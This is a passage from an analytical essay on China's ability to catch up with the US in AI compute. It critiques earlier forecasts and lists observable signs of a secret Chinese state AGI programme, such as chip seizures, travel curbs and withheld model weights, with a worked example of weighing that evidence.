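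Forecasters also compare what the follower will be able to make with what the leader made years earlier. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that 7-nanometre chips were "enough" for China, because Nvidia had used a similar process for its A100. He thought China had a reasonable chance of making such chips on a large scale within a few years. But the A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since improved its chips and sold far more of them. Even in Rhodium's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2027 would have only about 6 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. China may well make chips on the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind and still be much further behind than he expected.

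Alexander makes a related mistake in his argument about chip sales by considering what the leader allows but not what the follower's government wants. He warned that selling China one of Nvidia's best chip models would cut America's compute advantage from 10–30 times to about two times. That assumed China would buy all it could, which is doubtful because Beijing has refused most H200s.

*AI 2027* puts two-thirds of China's compute into one project, which would be hard to manage within a year. Counting chips that can't be pooled makes a programme look stronger than it would be. The AI Futures Project knew it was being generous to China when it assumed rapid Chinese centralisation and weak American enforcement, and it still concluded that America would stay ahead. The assumption works well as an upper limit, but it isn't the most likely outcome.

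Aschenbrenner's comparison with Google has the same weakness. He pointed out that Google looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. Google could move its own chips and staff to the new task, whereas Beijing would have to take them from many companies, and all of China has less than half as much AI compute as Google alone. The comparison applies better to a trailing United States, which would have plenty of compute but would need time to organise it.

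Many accounts leave out the recognition delay because they count only from the follower's decision to act. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants play senior American officials who learn that Beijing has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. RAND invented this programme for the exercise and does not predict it. The decision and the orders take three to 12 months, so even a programme that met its target would finish 15 to 24 months after the American advance that provoked it.

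The budget in the exercise would be more than three times the annual funding in Beijing's data-centre plan. If each H100-equivalent cost as much as at Huawei's Horinger site, the budget would pay for about 2.5 million. That is about four times the pessimistic projection of Huawei's 2027 output and just under the optimistic one, so the programme might be unable to spend its money in time.

### Signs that an emergency programme has begun

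| Sign | State by December 2026 | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes over companies' chips | Unknown. It is building a national computing network, but an order to companies could stay secret | Strong |
| Laboratories merge under state control | No public sign | Strong |
| Beijing suddenly admits large numbers of foreign chips | No. In November about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong | Fairly strong |
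| Researchers can't travel freely | Yes, for some leading staff and their families | Weak alone |
| Developers stop publishing weights | Partly. Some flagship models are closed, and export rules are in draft | Weak alone |

The travel limits have gone furthest. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced restrictions since earlier in 2026. In September, Beijing began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that China also introduced exit bans that month for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security.

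A country starting a secret project would take these measures, but they have another likely explanation. Beijing feared losing technology after Meta bought Manus, and it has restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and state executives for years. A full travel ban on ordinary researchers would be more worrying, especially if the government also moved them to new workplaces.

The evidence on open releases is mixed. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. October's draft export rules would cover models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, among others. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still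 use many of the affected services online. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a reminder that Beijing could stop the releases, not as a decision to do so.

Companies have already become more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This is weak evidence of an emergency, because Alibaba had also withheld the weights of a strong model in March, before Mythos appeared. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models before release. That could be a sensible safety measure, but it would also let the state keep a more dangerous version for itself, and outsiders can't tell which is happening.

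An analyst should ask how much more likely each sign is if a secret programme exists than if it doesn't. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent estimate that there is one. Travel limits that are twice as likely with a programme would raise that estimate to 18 per cent. A large transfer of company chips to the state that is 20 times as likely with a programme would instead raise it from 10 to 69 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why one strong sign can matter more than several weak ones. The analyst also can't simply add weak signs together when they have the same cause, such as a general fear of leaks.

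A secret transfer of chips might still show up in the companies' services. Several developers might limit new subscriptions, raise prices or postpone models at about the same time, because their customers and researchers would have fewer chips to share. The American rule on rented compute could cause the same problems in early 2027, so companies that depend heavily on foreign data centres, such as Moonshot, would then be poor indicators. Unexplained shortages at companies that run mostly on chips inside China would be stronger evidence of a transfer.
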